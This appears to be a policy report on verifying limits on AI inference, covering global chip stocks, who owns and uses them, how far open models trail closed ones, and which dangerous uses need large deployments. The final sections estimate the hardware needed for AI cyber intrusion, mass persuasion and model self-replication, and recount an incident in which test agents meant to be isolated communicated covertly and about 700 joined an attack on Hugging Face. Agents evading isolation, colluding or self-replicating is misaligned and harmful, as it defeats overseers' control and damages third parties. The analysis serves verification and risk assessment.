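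CoreWeave held about 850,000 H100e and xAI, now part of SpaceX, about 550,000. Subtracting all the named holdings from 20 million leaves roughly 3.4 million H100e whose owners the dataset doesn't name. Many belong to smaller AI cloud companies, of which there are at least dozens. Others belong to projects backed by governments outside the United States and to Tesla, which has reported 120,000 H100e for training. A verifier could therefore reach about five-sixths of the stock through seven American companies and the Chinese government, but would need to go through many more owners to reach the rest.

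### Who uses them

Most leading AI developers don't own the chips they use. In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of how much computing capacity five of them had for research, training and inference at the end of 2025.

| Developer | H100e in use, December 2025 | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Electrical power that the company disclosed |
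| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | An estimated share of Google's chips |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | A competitor's estimate of its power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | An estimated share of Meta's chips |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Its known data centers |

The OpenAI estimate is probably the easiest to check. The company disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of capacity, and Epoch AI thinks there is a 90% chance that this figure covers only the computing equipment. If it also includes cooling and other overheads, the number of chips is lower. Epoch also assumes that OpenAI's suppliers installed different generations of Nvidia chips in the same proportions as Nvidia sold them, after a delay, which gives about 890 H100e per megawatt. OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025 implies 1.64 million H100e,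 only 6% less than the power-based estimate. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when spending implies 506,000 and power implies 384,000.

Anthropic's figure is less certain because the power estimate of 1.4 gigawatts comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors. The estimate is about three-quarters of OpenAI's power, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Anthropic's capacity may have grown late in the year, or its chips may have been cheaper.

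The calculation for Google DeepMind multiplies three uncertain numbers: the H100e Google owns (4.98 million), the share of them that is running (69%), and the share of those serving DeepMind's work (46%). The last share could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two-thirds.

The five central estimates total 6.1 million H100e, which is 38% of the world's operating capacity if 16 million H100e were running and 51% if 12 million were. But a longer installation delay would also reduce the estimates for Google and Meta, so the five probably used less than half in either case.

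### Why owner, user and location differ

One data center can involve several parties. At the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, the developers Crusoe and Blue Owl own or partly own the site, Oracle reportedly buys all the chips, and OpenAI uses them. The user can also change while the chips stay in place under the same owner. SpaceX's Colossus 1 in Memphis served xAI until May 2026, when Anthropic agreed to rent all of its roughly 280,000 H100e. A monthly record of each developer's use would have shown a shift equal to more than a fifth of Anthropic's total at the end of 2025.

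Epoch AI used customs records and data on domestic production to estimate that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reported shares of about 75% for the United States and 15% for China, but its earlier dataset of large clusters covered only part of the world's capacity.

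China's share is 10% by location and 5% by ownership. The two figures cover different periods, and customs records may also include some smuggled chips. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, this gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling.

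| Distribution | Latest estimate | Where a verifier needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | Five American companies held 71% at the end of 2025 | To decide who must register chips |
| Users | Five developers probably used less than half at the end of 2025 | To check a limit on each provider |
| Locations | 72% in the United States and about 10% in China, for chips sold since 2022 | To send inspectors and check a limit on each country |

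A limit on each country is the easiest of these to check with existing kinds of evidence, because chips move slowly and leave customs records. A limit on each provider needs figures that can change with a contract and that depend on companies' accounting. Anthropic pays for the capacity that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to run its models for their customers, so Epoch AI includes it in Anthropic's total, where it makes up roughly 10%. OpenAI didn't pay Microsoft for the equivalent capacity, so its total leaves that out. Including it could raise OpenAI's total by up to about 25%. So two companies could report the same amount of computing while running quite different amounts of inference.

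### How much of the stock runs inference

Epoch AI estimates how much computing capacity developers use in total, but there is much less evidence on how they divide it between training and inference. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its capacity roughly evenly in 2025 between inference and research and development (R&D), which includes training. R&D took a larger share in 2024. Anthropic spent most of its computing budget on research and training in 2025.

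If the same shares applied at the end of the year, OpenAI was using about 870,000 H100e for inference and Anthropic fewer than 600,000. Together they were using less than a tenth of the 16 million H100e in operation. Microsoft's service for OpenAI models might add 440,000. A verifier who watched only these companies' inference would cover some of the most capable models but only a small part of the hardware that could run inference.

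How Google divides its computing is less clear. The company's finance chief has said that about half of its machine-learning capacity served its cloud business in 2025. SemiAnalysis estimates that about 40% of all Google's computing went to training at DeepMind, none of which would count as cloud business. If both are right, only about 10% was left for the consumer version of Gemini, AI answers in search, advertising, maps and everything else, a tension that Epoch AI points out.

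Choosing which posts and advertisements to show people is also inference, so an agreement would have to specify whether its limit covers this use. Meta does this with large neural networks, which make trillions of recommendations a day. By Epoch AI's central estimate, about half of Meta's 1.7 million working H100e trained and ran such systems at the end of 2025, which is about as much capacity as OpenAI used for inference. If the limit covered these systems, Meta could exceed it without running any chatbots. Otherwise, inspectors would have to check that chips declared for advertising weren't running agents.

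Even an accurate split between training and inference would soon go out of date if operators moved servers from one to the other every night, as DeepSeek did. A verifier therefore needs to know the total number of chips, as well as how many currently run inference, to work out how much inference a party could start at short notice.

### What the chips could produce

Epoch AI has also used the serving formulas described earlier to estimate how many tokens part of this stock could generate. The estimate covers the Blackwell-generation chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, which Epoch AI counted as about 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s. These chips represent about 40% of the world's AI computing power. The calculation assumes that they all run Kimi K2.6, the open-weight model with a trillion weights, in racks of 72, and that every user gets at least 35 tokens a second.

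| Length of question, with a 1,000-token answer | Output tokens a second, all Blackwell chips |
|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens, typical of general use | 20 billion |
| 25,000 tokens, typical of coding agents | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens, typical of long coding sessions | 500 million |

At 35 tokens a second per answer, these totals correspond to between 14 million and 570 million answers in progress at once. The fortyfold range comes entirely from the length of the questions. The same limit on output tokens could therefore correspond to very different amounts of hardware. For example, two providers could each produce a billion tokens a day even if one had forty times as many chips as the other.

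These figures describe potential output, assuming that every chip sold is already installed, that none train models or rank advertisements, and that enough requests arrive at all hours to keep the chips busy. Developers actually keep much of their capacity for research, and demand falls at night. The figures also exclude the other 60% of the world's computing power, which would add more tokens, though probably fewer per H100e because older chips serve large models less efficiently.

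Actual use appears to be much lower, at least for short questions. The research publication Exponential View estimates that all providers together processed 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second, and most of those were probably input. If there were eight input tokens for every output token, providers generated about 570 million output tokens a second, about 3% of the 20 billion that the Blackwell chips could produce. This percentage doesn't measure how busy the chips were, because many of the tokens probably came from smaller models, which need less computation, and others came from chips outside the Blackwell generation.

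Epoch AI expects capacity for a model of fixed size to grow about 3.4-fold a year, based on yearly growth of 3.4 times in arithmetic and 4.1 times in memory bandwidth. At that rate, capacity would rise from 20 billion tokens a second at the end of 2025 to 68 billion a year later. The newer one-year growth figures, 2.6 times for arithmetic and 4.6 times for agentic inference, fall on either side of this rate. Use has been growing faster, by around ten times a year. If use kept growing that fast, the spare capacity would disappear within a few years, and a limit on inference that barely affected anyone today could soon affect most large providers.

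### What the estimates leave out

Epoch AI's estimates leave out chips sold before 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for most other makers, but these make little difference to the total. If the stock triples every year, chips sold more than two years ago make up only about 11% of it, even if they all still work. For the same reason, Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips, which makes its estimate slightly too high.

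Most smuggled chips are counted in the world total but attributed to the wrong owner, because Nvidia sold them, often to server assemblers or small Asian cloud companies, before someone shipped them to China. Epoch AI estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e reached mainland China this way in 2024 and 2025. Its central estimate for Nvidia chips that China has bought legally since 2022 is 400,000. At the upper end, smuggled chips would make up nearly half of the 3.4 million H100e with unnamed owners.

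The AI Futures Project estimates that the American and Chinese governments could together locate 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% of 20 million H100e is 300,000, which equals Epoch AI's lowest figure for smuggled chips alone. The governments could reach 98.5% only if China found and declared most of its smuggled chips, or if very few other chips were hidden.

The available figures omit some chips that run AI. Epoch AI's figure for Meta leaves out the chips Meta designs itself, of which it has deployed hundreds of thousands. The figures also omit the custom hardware inside Tesla's cars, where the company does most of its inference. The sales data cover only dedicated AI chips, so they exclude gaming cards, ordinary workstations and phones.

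On arithmetic alone, gaming cards add too much capacity to ignore, though Nvidia's revenue gives only a very rough idea of how much. Data-center products brought in about 88% of that revenue in 2024, leaving 12% for gaming cards and everything else. An H100 cost roughly $31,000, based on MIRI's price for sixteen. Suppose a top gaming card costs $2,000 and does 40% as much arithmetic, so that matching one H100 costs $5,000. If the entire 12% came from such cards and the entire 88% from H100s, the cards would have supplied about 85% as much arithmetic as the H100s. The real figure was probably lower, because some of the 12% came from other products and many gaming cards are weaker. It has probably fallen since, because Nvidia sold almost three times as much AI computing power in 2025 as in 2024.

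Their usable capacity is much smaller. Ten million such cards, each with 32 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 1.8 terabytes a second (again assumed figures), would equal 4 million H100e, half as much arithmetic as the Blackwell chips in Epoch AI's calculation. But no single card could hold Kimi K2.6, and splitting the model over 16 cards would require fast connections that homes don't have.

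Each card could run a smaller model, such as one with 30 billion weights, which take up 15 gigabytes at 4 bits each. If the card achieved 30% of its rated bandwidth, as Epoch AI found for data-center systems, and used every weight for each token, it would generate about 36 tokens a second for one user. All 10 million cards running at once would produce 360 million tokens a second. That is less than 2% of the Blackwell chips' 20 billion, even though the cards would be running a much smaller model. If owners used their cards for an average of an hour a day, the total would average 15 million tokens a second.

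Data center chips also sit idle, but less often. Epoch AI counts the capacity available to developers, whether or not it is in use. To check its estimate of CoreWeave's chips against the company's revenue, it assumed that customers used 80% of them. A gaming card used for an hour a day is busy 4% of the time. An operator who put the cards in one building and served many users from each could narrow both gaps, but the site would look more like a small data center and be easier to find.

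Workstations with a lot of memory are an exception. One with 600 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 0.8 terabytes a second could hold all of Kimi K2.6, a trillion-weight model. With a single user, it would need to read only the 32 billion weights used for each token, or 16 gigabytes. At 30% of its rated bandwidth it would generate about 15 tokens a second, which is slow but faster than most people read. Such a machine might do only a few percent of an H100's arithmetic, so thousands of them would hardly change the world's total inference capacity.

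## Is frontier inference concentrating or spreading?

The figures on ownership and use describe the end of 2025. An agreement would have to work for years after that, so it matters whether inference is concentrating or spreading. People often merge three questions about this: who produces most of the world's tokens, where the best models run, and what hardware can run a model of some fixed capability. Inference could be concentrated by the first two measures and still be spreading by the third. For example, a few companies could produce most tokens and keep their best models in a dozen buildings, while a gaming computer runs a model as good as the best of the year before.

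The kind of concentration that matters depends on the rule. A limit on each large provider covers more of the world's inference if a few companies produce most of the tokens. A rule that the most capable models may run only at approved sites is easier to check if their weights stay private. A rule meant to keep a particular capability out of general use fails once ordinary hardware can run a published model with that capability.

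### The growing share of OpenAI and Anthropic

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15–20% of the world's operating AI computing power at the end of 2025. Later estimates for each developer put their combined share at 18% if the equivalent of 16 million H100 chips was running worldwide, or 24% if it was 12 million. Their share was rising. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, because it tripled the power capacity of its data centers each year and newer chips do more work per watt. The world's total stock roughly tripled in 2025.

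Epoch AI illustrates where this could lead with a calculation that it calls naive. Suppose the two companies start with 20% and keep quadrupling their computing power every year while the world's total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year:

share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

That gives 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five, which Epoch AI rounds to about 80%. Starting from 15% instead would give 63% after five years.

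The calculation also relies on a strong assumption that growth in everyone else's computing power will slow sharply. For the total to keep tripling each year, that growth would have to fall from 2.75-fold in the first year to 1.3-fold in the fifth. If it stayed at 2.75-fold a year, OpenAI and Anthropic would have 62% of the total after five years.

The evidence for 2026 pointed to continued fast growth. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing that year, three times as much as in 2025. Some outside forecasters expected each of the two companies to have 5–6 gigawatts by the end of the year, about three times OpenAI's capacity a year earlier. OpenAI itself forecast "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. If that means 12, its capacity would grow about 2.5-fold a year, a little more slowly than before.

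The 80% figure looks more like an upper limit than a forecast, because a lack of money may stop the trend first. Total spending on AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Once the two companies use most of the chips, they can't grow much faster than chip production does. Epoch AI calculates that continued fourfold growth would then require spending to more than double every year, which would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up the economy.

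This figure is also a share of all AI computing, not just inference. Both companies use much of their capacity for research and training, so their share of the world's inference could be well below their share of its chips.

Smaller companies have to compete with larger ones for chips. The hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely cause. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter. The company could afford to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, which is close to what OpenAI spent on all its cloud computing in 2025.

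### Other companies that serve models

Open-weight models let companies that have never trained a frontier model run a large inference business. Fireworks, a cloud company that serves open models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026). That was twice the volume at the end of March of OpenAI's API, which connects other companies' software to OpenAI's models. The comparison overstates Fireworks' size relative to OpenAI because it leaves out ChatGPT and nearly five months of OpenAI's growth.

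Such volumes are hard to turn into market shares. Exponential View estimates about 440 trillion tokens a day across all providers, which would give Fireworks 9%. But Alibaba reports hundreds of trillions a day for its own system, which would give it around half of the total or more. Either the total has grown a great deal since that estimate or the companies count tokens differently, for example by including text that their machines read from a cache.

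No public source seems to show how inference in 2026 is split among independent clouds, companies' own servers and personal devices. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) says that frontier models in central clouds handle most queries, but doesn't give a percentage.

A verifier would have to monitor a company like Fireworks as one more provider, but it would be hard to overlook. If one-ninth of its tokens were output and all of them came from Kimi K2.6, it would need about 4,000 clusters of 16 H100s, or 63,000 chips, even if each cluster produced 13,000 output tokens a second. The real number is probably lower, since some tokens would come from smaller models or newer chips, but the company would still need large data centers and a lot of electricity. Open models can therefore spread inference among more companies without moving much of it to small or hidden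 sites.

### Why the best models stay in large data centers

Developers of the most capable models mostly keep the weights private. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In its May 2026 table, the best open-weight model is Kimi K2.6, scoring about 152. At least 14 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta score higher. Unless someone steals the weights, these closed models run only where their developers and cloud partners choose.

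Some companies that release open models keep others closed. Alibaba has released many open models, but it offers Qwen 3.6 Plus only through its API. The supply of capable open models depends on a small number of developers, several of them Chinese, who could stop publishing.

Long tasks also favor large sites, even for open models, because long histories fill the cache. With Kimi K2.6, a hundred sessions of 128,000 tokens need about 450 gigabytes of cache, nearly as much memory as the model's weights, and a rack has enough for both.

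Personal computers are much more limited. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, follows the most expensive MacBook Pro from May 2024 to May 2026. Its maximum memory stayed at 128 gigabytes. On recent versions, generation slows by 30–50% once the text is longer than about 10,000 tokens, and the larger models that fit in memory are only marginally usable beyond 64,000. These lengths are plenty for most conversations, but typical coding sessions start with 25,000 tokens or more.

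### How far open models trail

Researchers usually express the gap between open and closed models as a lag, the time between a closed model first reaching a score and an open model matching it. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models lagged the closed frontier by an average of four months between January and May 2026. The average difference in score was 8 ECI points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated a lag of three months and a difference of 7 points.

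The difference between three months and four is too small to establish a trend, because the scores are uncertain. Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026 with a score of 151.6. The first closed model in the table to reach that level is Gemini 3 Pro, from five months earlier. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4, which is below GPT-5 (August 2025), to 159.3, almost exactly the score of GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026). This one model could therefore have been anywhere from eight months behind the frontier to level with it. An average over several models is more reliable.

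In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which measures how far two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, lag behind closed models at attacking computer systems. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months before it, and V4-Pro did as well as one from five months before it.

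AISI also let the models attack simulated networks without human help. One of these, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't a leading model for cyber tasks even when it was released, so V4-Pro's lag on this test was probably longer than seven months. AISI gives less weight to the simulated networks because it has only a few of them. The results also can't show whether a model stalled because it lacked cyber skill or lost track of a long plan.

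AISI puts the overall lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. Newer results listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* are near the upper end of that range.

| What researchers tested | Published | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General capability (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| General capability (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months on average |
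| Short cyber tasks, two Chinese models (AISI) | July 2026 | 4–5 months |
| Long simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 (AISI) | July 2026 | Just under 7 months |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

Epoch AI and AISI use different cyber tests, so the rows from July and October don't show that the gap widened in between.

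Open models are also cheaper, which gives customers a reason to use them even though they lag. AISI calculates that, at the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

### Whether benchmarks flatter open models

Critics think the real lag is longer. Developers can raise a model's score on a public benchmark by training it on very similar tasks, but the model may improve much less at other work. Cloutier and colleagues report that Kimi K3 may score higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on their own benchmarks, yet SemiAnalysis' staff still prefer Fable for daily work. Cloutier and colleagues attribute this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model, but also to the fact that benchmarks measure real work poorly. AISI's results on long attacks fit the same pattern,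 since a model that does well on short exercises may still fail to finish a long job.

The usual method is also limited because it can only measure the lag at capability levels that open models have already reached. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined benchmark score. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 and matched GPT-5.4, a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. By then Fable 5 had reached 60. Nobody could yet know how long open models would take to reach that score, and it could be much longer than 3.4 months if closed models had just made an unusually large advance. AISI makes a similar caveat about Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen.

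This may explain why two governments' assessments of GLM-5.2 sound different. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, concludes that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber tasks when it was released, but "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. AISI finds it trailed by only a few months. Both can be right if closed models improved a lot in those months.

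Some evidence points the other way. AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimate open models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into eras and measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. They conclude that this time halves with every era. It was 8.5 months in the "reasoning" era, which began with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, and 4.8 months in the current "agentic" era, from Claude Opus 4.5 to Kimi K2.6. But there have been only three eras, and the result depends on which closed model is chosen to start each one. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same benchmarks, and open models needed six months to match it.

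Whether open models lag closed ones by four months or a year makes only a modest difference to a limit on inference. If an agreement monitored only closed models, others could run something equivalent in about a year even on the longer estimate, which is less time than most treaties take to negotiate. The lag would grow substantially only if developers stopped publishing their best open models or could no longer keep up with closed ones.

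### From a server to a gaming card

These lags apply to open models of any size, including those that need a whole server. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single top gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3 30B scored 53 in July 2025 on the version of the Artificial Analysis index then in use. OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 in December 2024, when it was among the best models available. Epoch AI warned that the lag in real use might be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks.

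That estimate is now more than a year old. The closest thing to an update is the laptop comparison in *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*. The best open model that a 128-gigabyte MacBook Pro could run scored 10 on a newer version of the index in May 2024 and 47 in May 2026. The article describes this as intelligence doubling every 10.7 months, but an index of benchmark scores has no natural unit, so a score of 40 doesn't mean twice the intelligence of 20. The increase is still large, and since the laptop's memory didn't change, nearly all of it came from better models and better compression.

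The runner-up, Qwen3.6 27B, is more relevant to gaming cards. It scored 46, one point less than the winner, but its weights take up only 15 gigabytes, so they would fit on a 32-gigabyte card with room left for the cache. The earlier calculation gave 36 tokens a second for one user with a model of about this size. The published scores come from uncompressed models, and according to the article, the compressed versions would probably score one to three points lower.

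The article doesn't convert these scores into a lag. *OpenJarvis* (2026), a paper on personal AI systems, gives a lag of 6 to 12 months on personal tasks for open models that run on consumer hardware, but it cites this figure from other work rather than measuring it. The best available estimate for 2026 is therefore the same as for 2025, but the evidence for it is weaker.

If the lags above hold and a dangerous capability first appears in a closed model in January, an open model on a single server might have it between May and August, and a gaming card might run such a model between July and the following January. A register of large clusters could delay the first of these steps only by restricting who trains and publishes such models. By the last step, the capability would run on hardware that the register doesn't cover.

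### What personal devices handle well

Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested how much work could move to personal devices. They gave about a million questions to more than 20 models they considered small enough to run locally, meaning models that use at most 20 billion weights per token. About half of the questions were real ChatGPT prompts, and most of the rest were reasoning problems. For the ChatGPT prompts, another model judged whether the local answer was at least as good as one from Qwen3-235B, then a leading open model. For the other questions, the researchers compared the answers with known solutions.

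Their main result is that local models can handle 88.7% of these questions. This figure is close to the average they report when they pick the best local model for each question, which a user can't do without knowing the answers. The best single model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, averaged 71.4%, and Qwen3-4B, which has four billion weights, averaged 49.6%.

Choosing the best of many answers also inflates scores on multiple-choice tests. On one of the tests, which offers ten options per question, at least one of ten models guessing at random would be right 65% of the time. Real models don't guess independently, so the effect is smaller, but it may help explain why the best local answers beat the best cloud answers on three of the four sets of questions.

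A local model could handle 23.2% of the same kinds of questions in 2023 and 71.3% in 2025. Local models did best on ordinary chat and worst on graduate-level questions in specialized fields. Reaching the 2025 figure requires a machine with far more memory than a phone, since gpt-oss-120B takes up about 63 gigabytes.

Most of these tests involved a single question and answer. Agent tasks are harder because an early mistake can ruin all the later steps. *Should SLMs be in the Driver's Seat?* (2026) compared small and large models from two families on AppWorld, a benchmark of agent tasks in simulated apps, and concluded that small models weren't ready to run such tasks on their own. *AgBench* (2026), which tests agents on personal devices, reports that moving them from the cloud to these devices makes them slower and less successful.

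Supporters of local AI reply that most people don't need a frontier model for everyday tasks. *Beyond Scaling* (2026) argues that small models are already good enough to schedule appointments, call other programs and summarize documents. It cites a 4-billion-weight model that performs about as well as the 671-billion-weight DeepSeek-R1 at searching for information and using tools. It concedes that small models remain far behind in open-ended science, loosely specified programming and tasks that need deep knowledge.

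Local models are also suited to looking things up in a set of documents. In *As We May Search* (2026), the best of four small models on an M1 laptop included the correct answer 56% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-4o mini in the cloud. But GPT-4o mini was a small model from 2024, so the result doesn't show how local models compare with the frontier models of 2026.

Actual use lags behind these results. *OpenJarvis* describes on-device models as still used only for trivial jobs such as completing text or adjusting its tone. Replacing an existing assistant's cloud model with a local one makes it perform worse. The researchers narrowed the gap by 13 to 32 percentage points by having a frontier model in the cloud diagnose the local system's failures and adjust its settings beforehand.

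Even if devices handled most questions, they might process few of the tokens. In a hypothetical case, 90 of every 100 requests are chats of 1,000 tokens and the other ten are agent tasks of 100,000 tokens. Moving every chat to a phone or laptop would remove 90% of the requests from the cloud but only about 8% of the tokens. This would barely change the volume a verifier measured at large providers, but a verifier who wanted to read requests could no longer see most conversations there.

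Many tasks may end up divided between the cloud and users' devices. *Should SLMs be in the Driver's Seat?* tested a design in which a large cloud model writes a program for the task, and a small model on the user's device interprets private data as the program runs. Adding the local model raised success rates by 2 to 15 percentage points. The cloud provider's log would contain the program but not the emails or documents that the local model read. An inspector could still count the cloud model's output tokens, and a limit on that model would still restrict the agent, because the device couldn't write the program by itself.

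## Which dangerous uses need large deployments

A capable model on a single server or gaming card matters to an agreement only if that much hardware is enough to do serious harm. It probably is for some uses, because one person needs only a few good answers. Other uses take many attempts, and some may take thousands of agents working for months. Limiting the volume of inference is therefore more effective against dangerous uses that need more of it.

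| Use | What the harm grows with | Hardware at which it could become serious | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological assistance | The quality of a few answers | Any machine that can run a good enough model | Reasoning |
| Cyber intrusion | The number of attempts and targets | One server or small cluster | Tests by AISI |
| Mass persuasion | The number of people reached | One or a few small clusters | Arithmetic |
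| Self-replication | The number of copies that keep running | One server for each copy of a large model | Arithmetic |
| Automated AI research | Agents, months and experiments | Thousands of chips, and perhaps far more | Company figures, many of them secret |

### Biological assistance

Suppose someone trying to make a pathogen asks a model 500 questions and gets answers of 2,000 tokens each, or a million tokens in all. A cluster of 16 H100s running Kimi K2.6 could generate them in about six minutes. A workstation with enough memory to hold the model would take about 19 hours at 15 tokens a second. Any limit on the number of tokens generated that was low enough to prevent this would also stop most ordinary use.

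More computation might improve the answers, but probably not by much. AISI's *More compute, more capability* gave models increasingly large token budgets on several kinds of task. The extra tokens helped most where an agent could check its own work, for example by running code, and little where feedback was weak or absent. On HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. Feedback is also slow in laboratory work, where an experiment can take days to fail. However, HealthBench doesn't test weapons work, and an agent with access to biological design software might get faster feedback.

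So the danger depends mainly on how good the model is and on what the person can do in a laboratory. Neither depends on the number of chips, once there are enough to run the model.

### Cyber intrusion

AISI's tests give a much better idea of how models' ability to carry out cyber attacks grows with inference. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, models could use up to 100 million tokens on each attempt at "The Last Ones", the 20-hour simulated attack. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. No model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens.

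These budgets cost little. AISI's figures for open and closed models range from $1.19 to about $85 for a run of 100 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports an average of around $10 a run and a maximum below $60 on shorter cyber tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens. In another project, AISI found that one model could discover a five-step attack on a misconfigured system for less than £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed the attack.

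The hardware needed is modest too. AISI's token budgets appear to count input as well as output. If an agent reads 25 tokens for each one it writes, as Epoch AI assumes for coding agents, a budget of 100 million tokens includes about 3.8 million of output. By the formulas used earlier, 16 H100s running Kimi K2.6 could serve 100 such agents at once, at about 24 output tokens a second each. Each run would take just under two days, so the cluster could complete about 50 a day. Most of those runs would probably fail because Kimi K2.6 is weaker than Mythos Preview, so the calculation shows only that a cluster of this size could process enough tokens.

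Repeated attempts can make up for a low success rate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success. At 1%, an attacker would need 100 attempts for a 63% chance. These figures assume that attempts are independent, but real attempts aren't, because a model may fail for the same reason every time and a defender who notices one attempt can block the rest. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the models started with access to the network. The results therefore show what a model can do to a small, poorly defended organization. AISI can't say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended one.

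A limit that reduced an attacker's token budget would have a small effect on their success rate. AISI finds that each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points. In its example, a model might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, which is about 5 points per doubling. Halving the larger budget would therefore lower the success rate from 30% to about 25%.

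Longer operations need far more tokens. AISI estimates that an agent uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a skilled person an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. At the same ratio of input to output, a billion tokens would take one agent about 18 days on the 16-chip cluster. A hundred agents could finish in under five hours if they divided the work perfectly. Scale therefore matters most to an attacker who is in a hurry or wants to attack many organizations at once.

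### Persuasion and self-replication

Mass persuasion doesn't need a huge deployment, because conversations are short. Suppose a campaign holds one conversation with each of 10 million people, and the model writes 2,000 tokens in each, for a total of 20 billion tokens. A cluster of 16 H100s would take 87 days to write them at 2,650 tokens a second. It would take 18 days at 13,000 tokens a second, a setting in which 1,000 people share the cluster and each gets slower replies. A hundred gaming cards running a smaller model could do it in about two months.

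These conversations might not change many minds. The main difficulty would be getting 10 million people to talk to the model, which takes accounts, advertising or a popular app. The companies that provide these are more likely to notice the campaign than an inspector who counts chips.

Self-replication means that a model copies itself to other machines and keeps running there without its owner's permission. It can start with a single server, which is enough to run one copy of Kimi K2.6. If the number of copies doubled every week, there would be about 1,000 after ten weeks, occupying about 8,000 chips at eight H200s per copy. The chips' owners would probably notice the missing capacity or unpaid bills. If a model broke into an ordinary office network, it would usually have nowhere to run a copy that large.

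A chip register could therefore slow the spread of a large model, particularly if registered hardware ran only approved weights. It would do much less to slow a model small enough to run on gaming cards. A limit on inference volume wouldn't stop the first copy of either model.

### Two counts of working agents

The best public record of many agents acting together comes from the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined it for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within five days. About 700 then took part in the attack.

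Having many agents seems to have helped. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. But although 700 agents joined, a smaller group might have managed the same attack. The incident also took days rather than months. It belongs with the uses that need many attempts, though near the upper end of that group.

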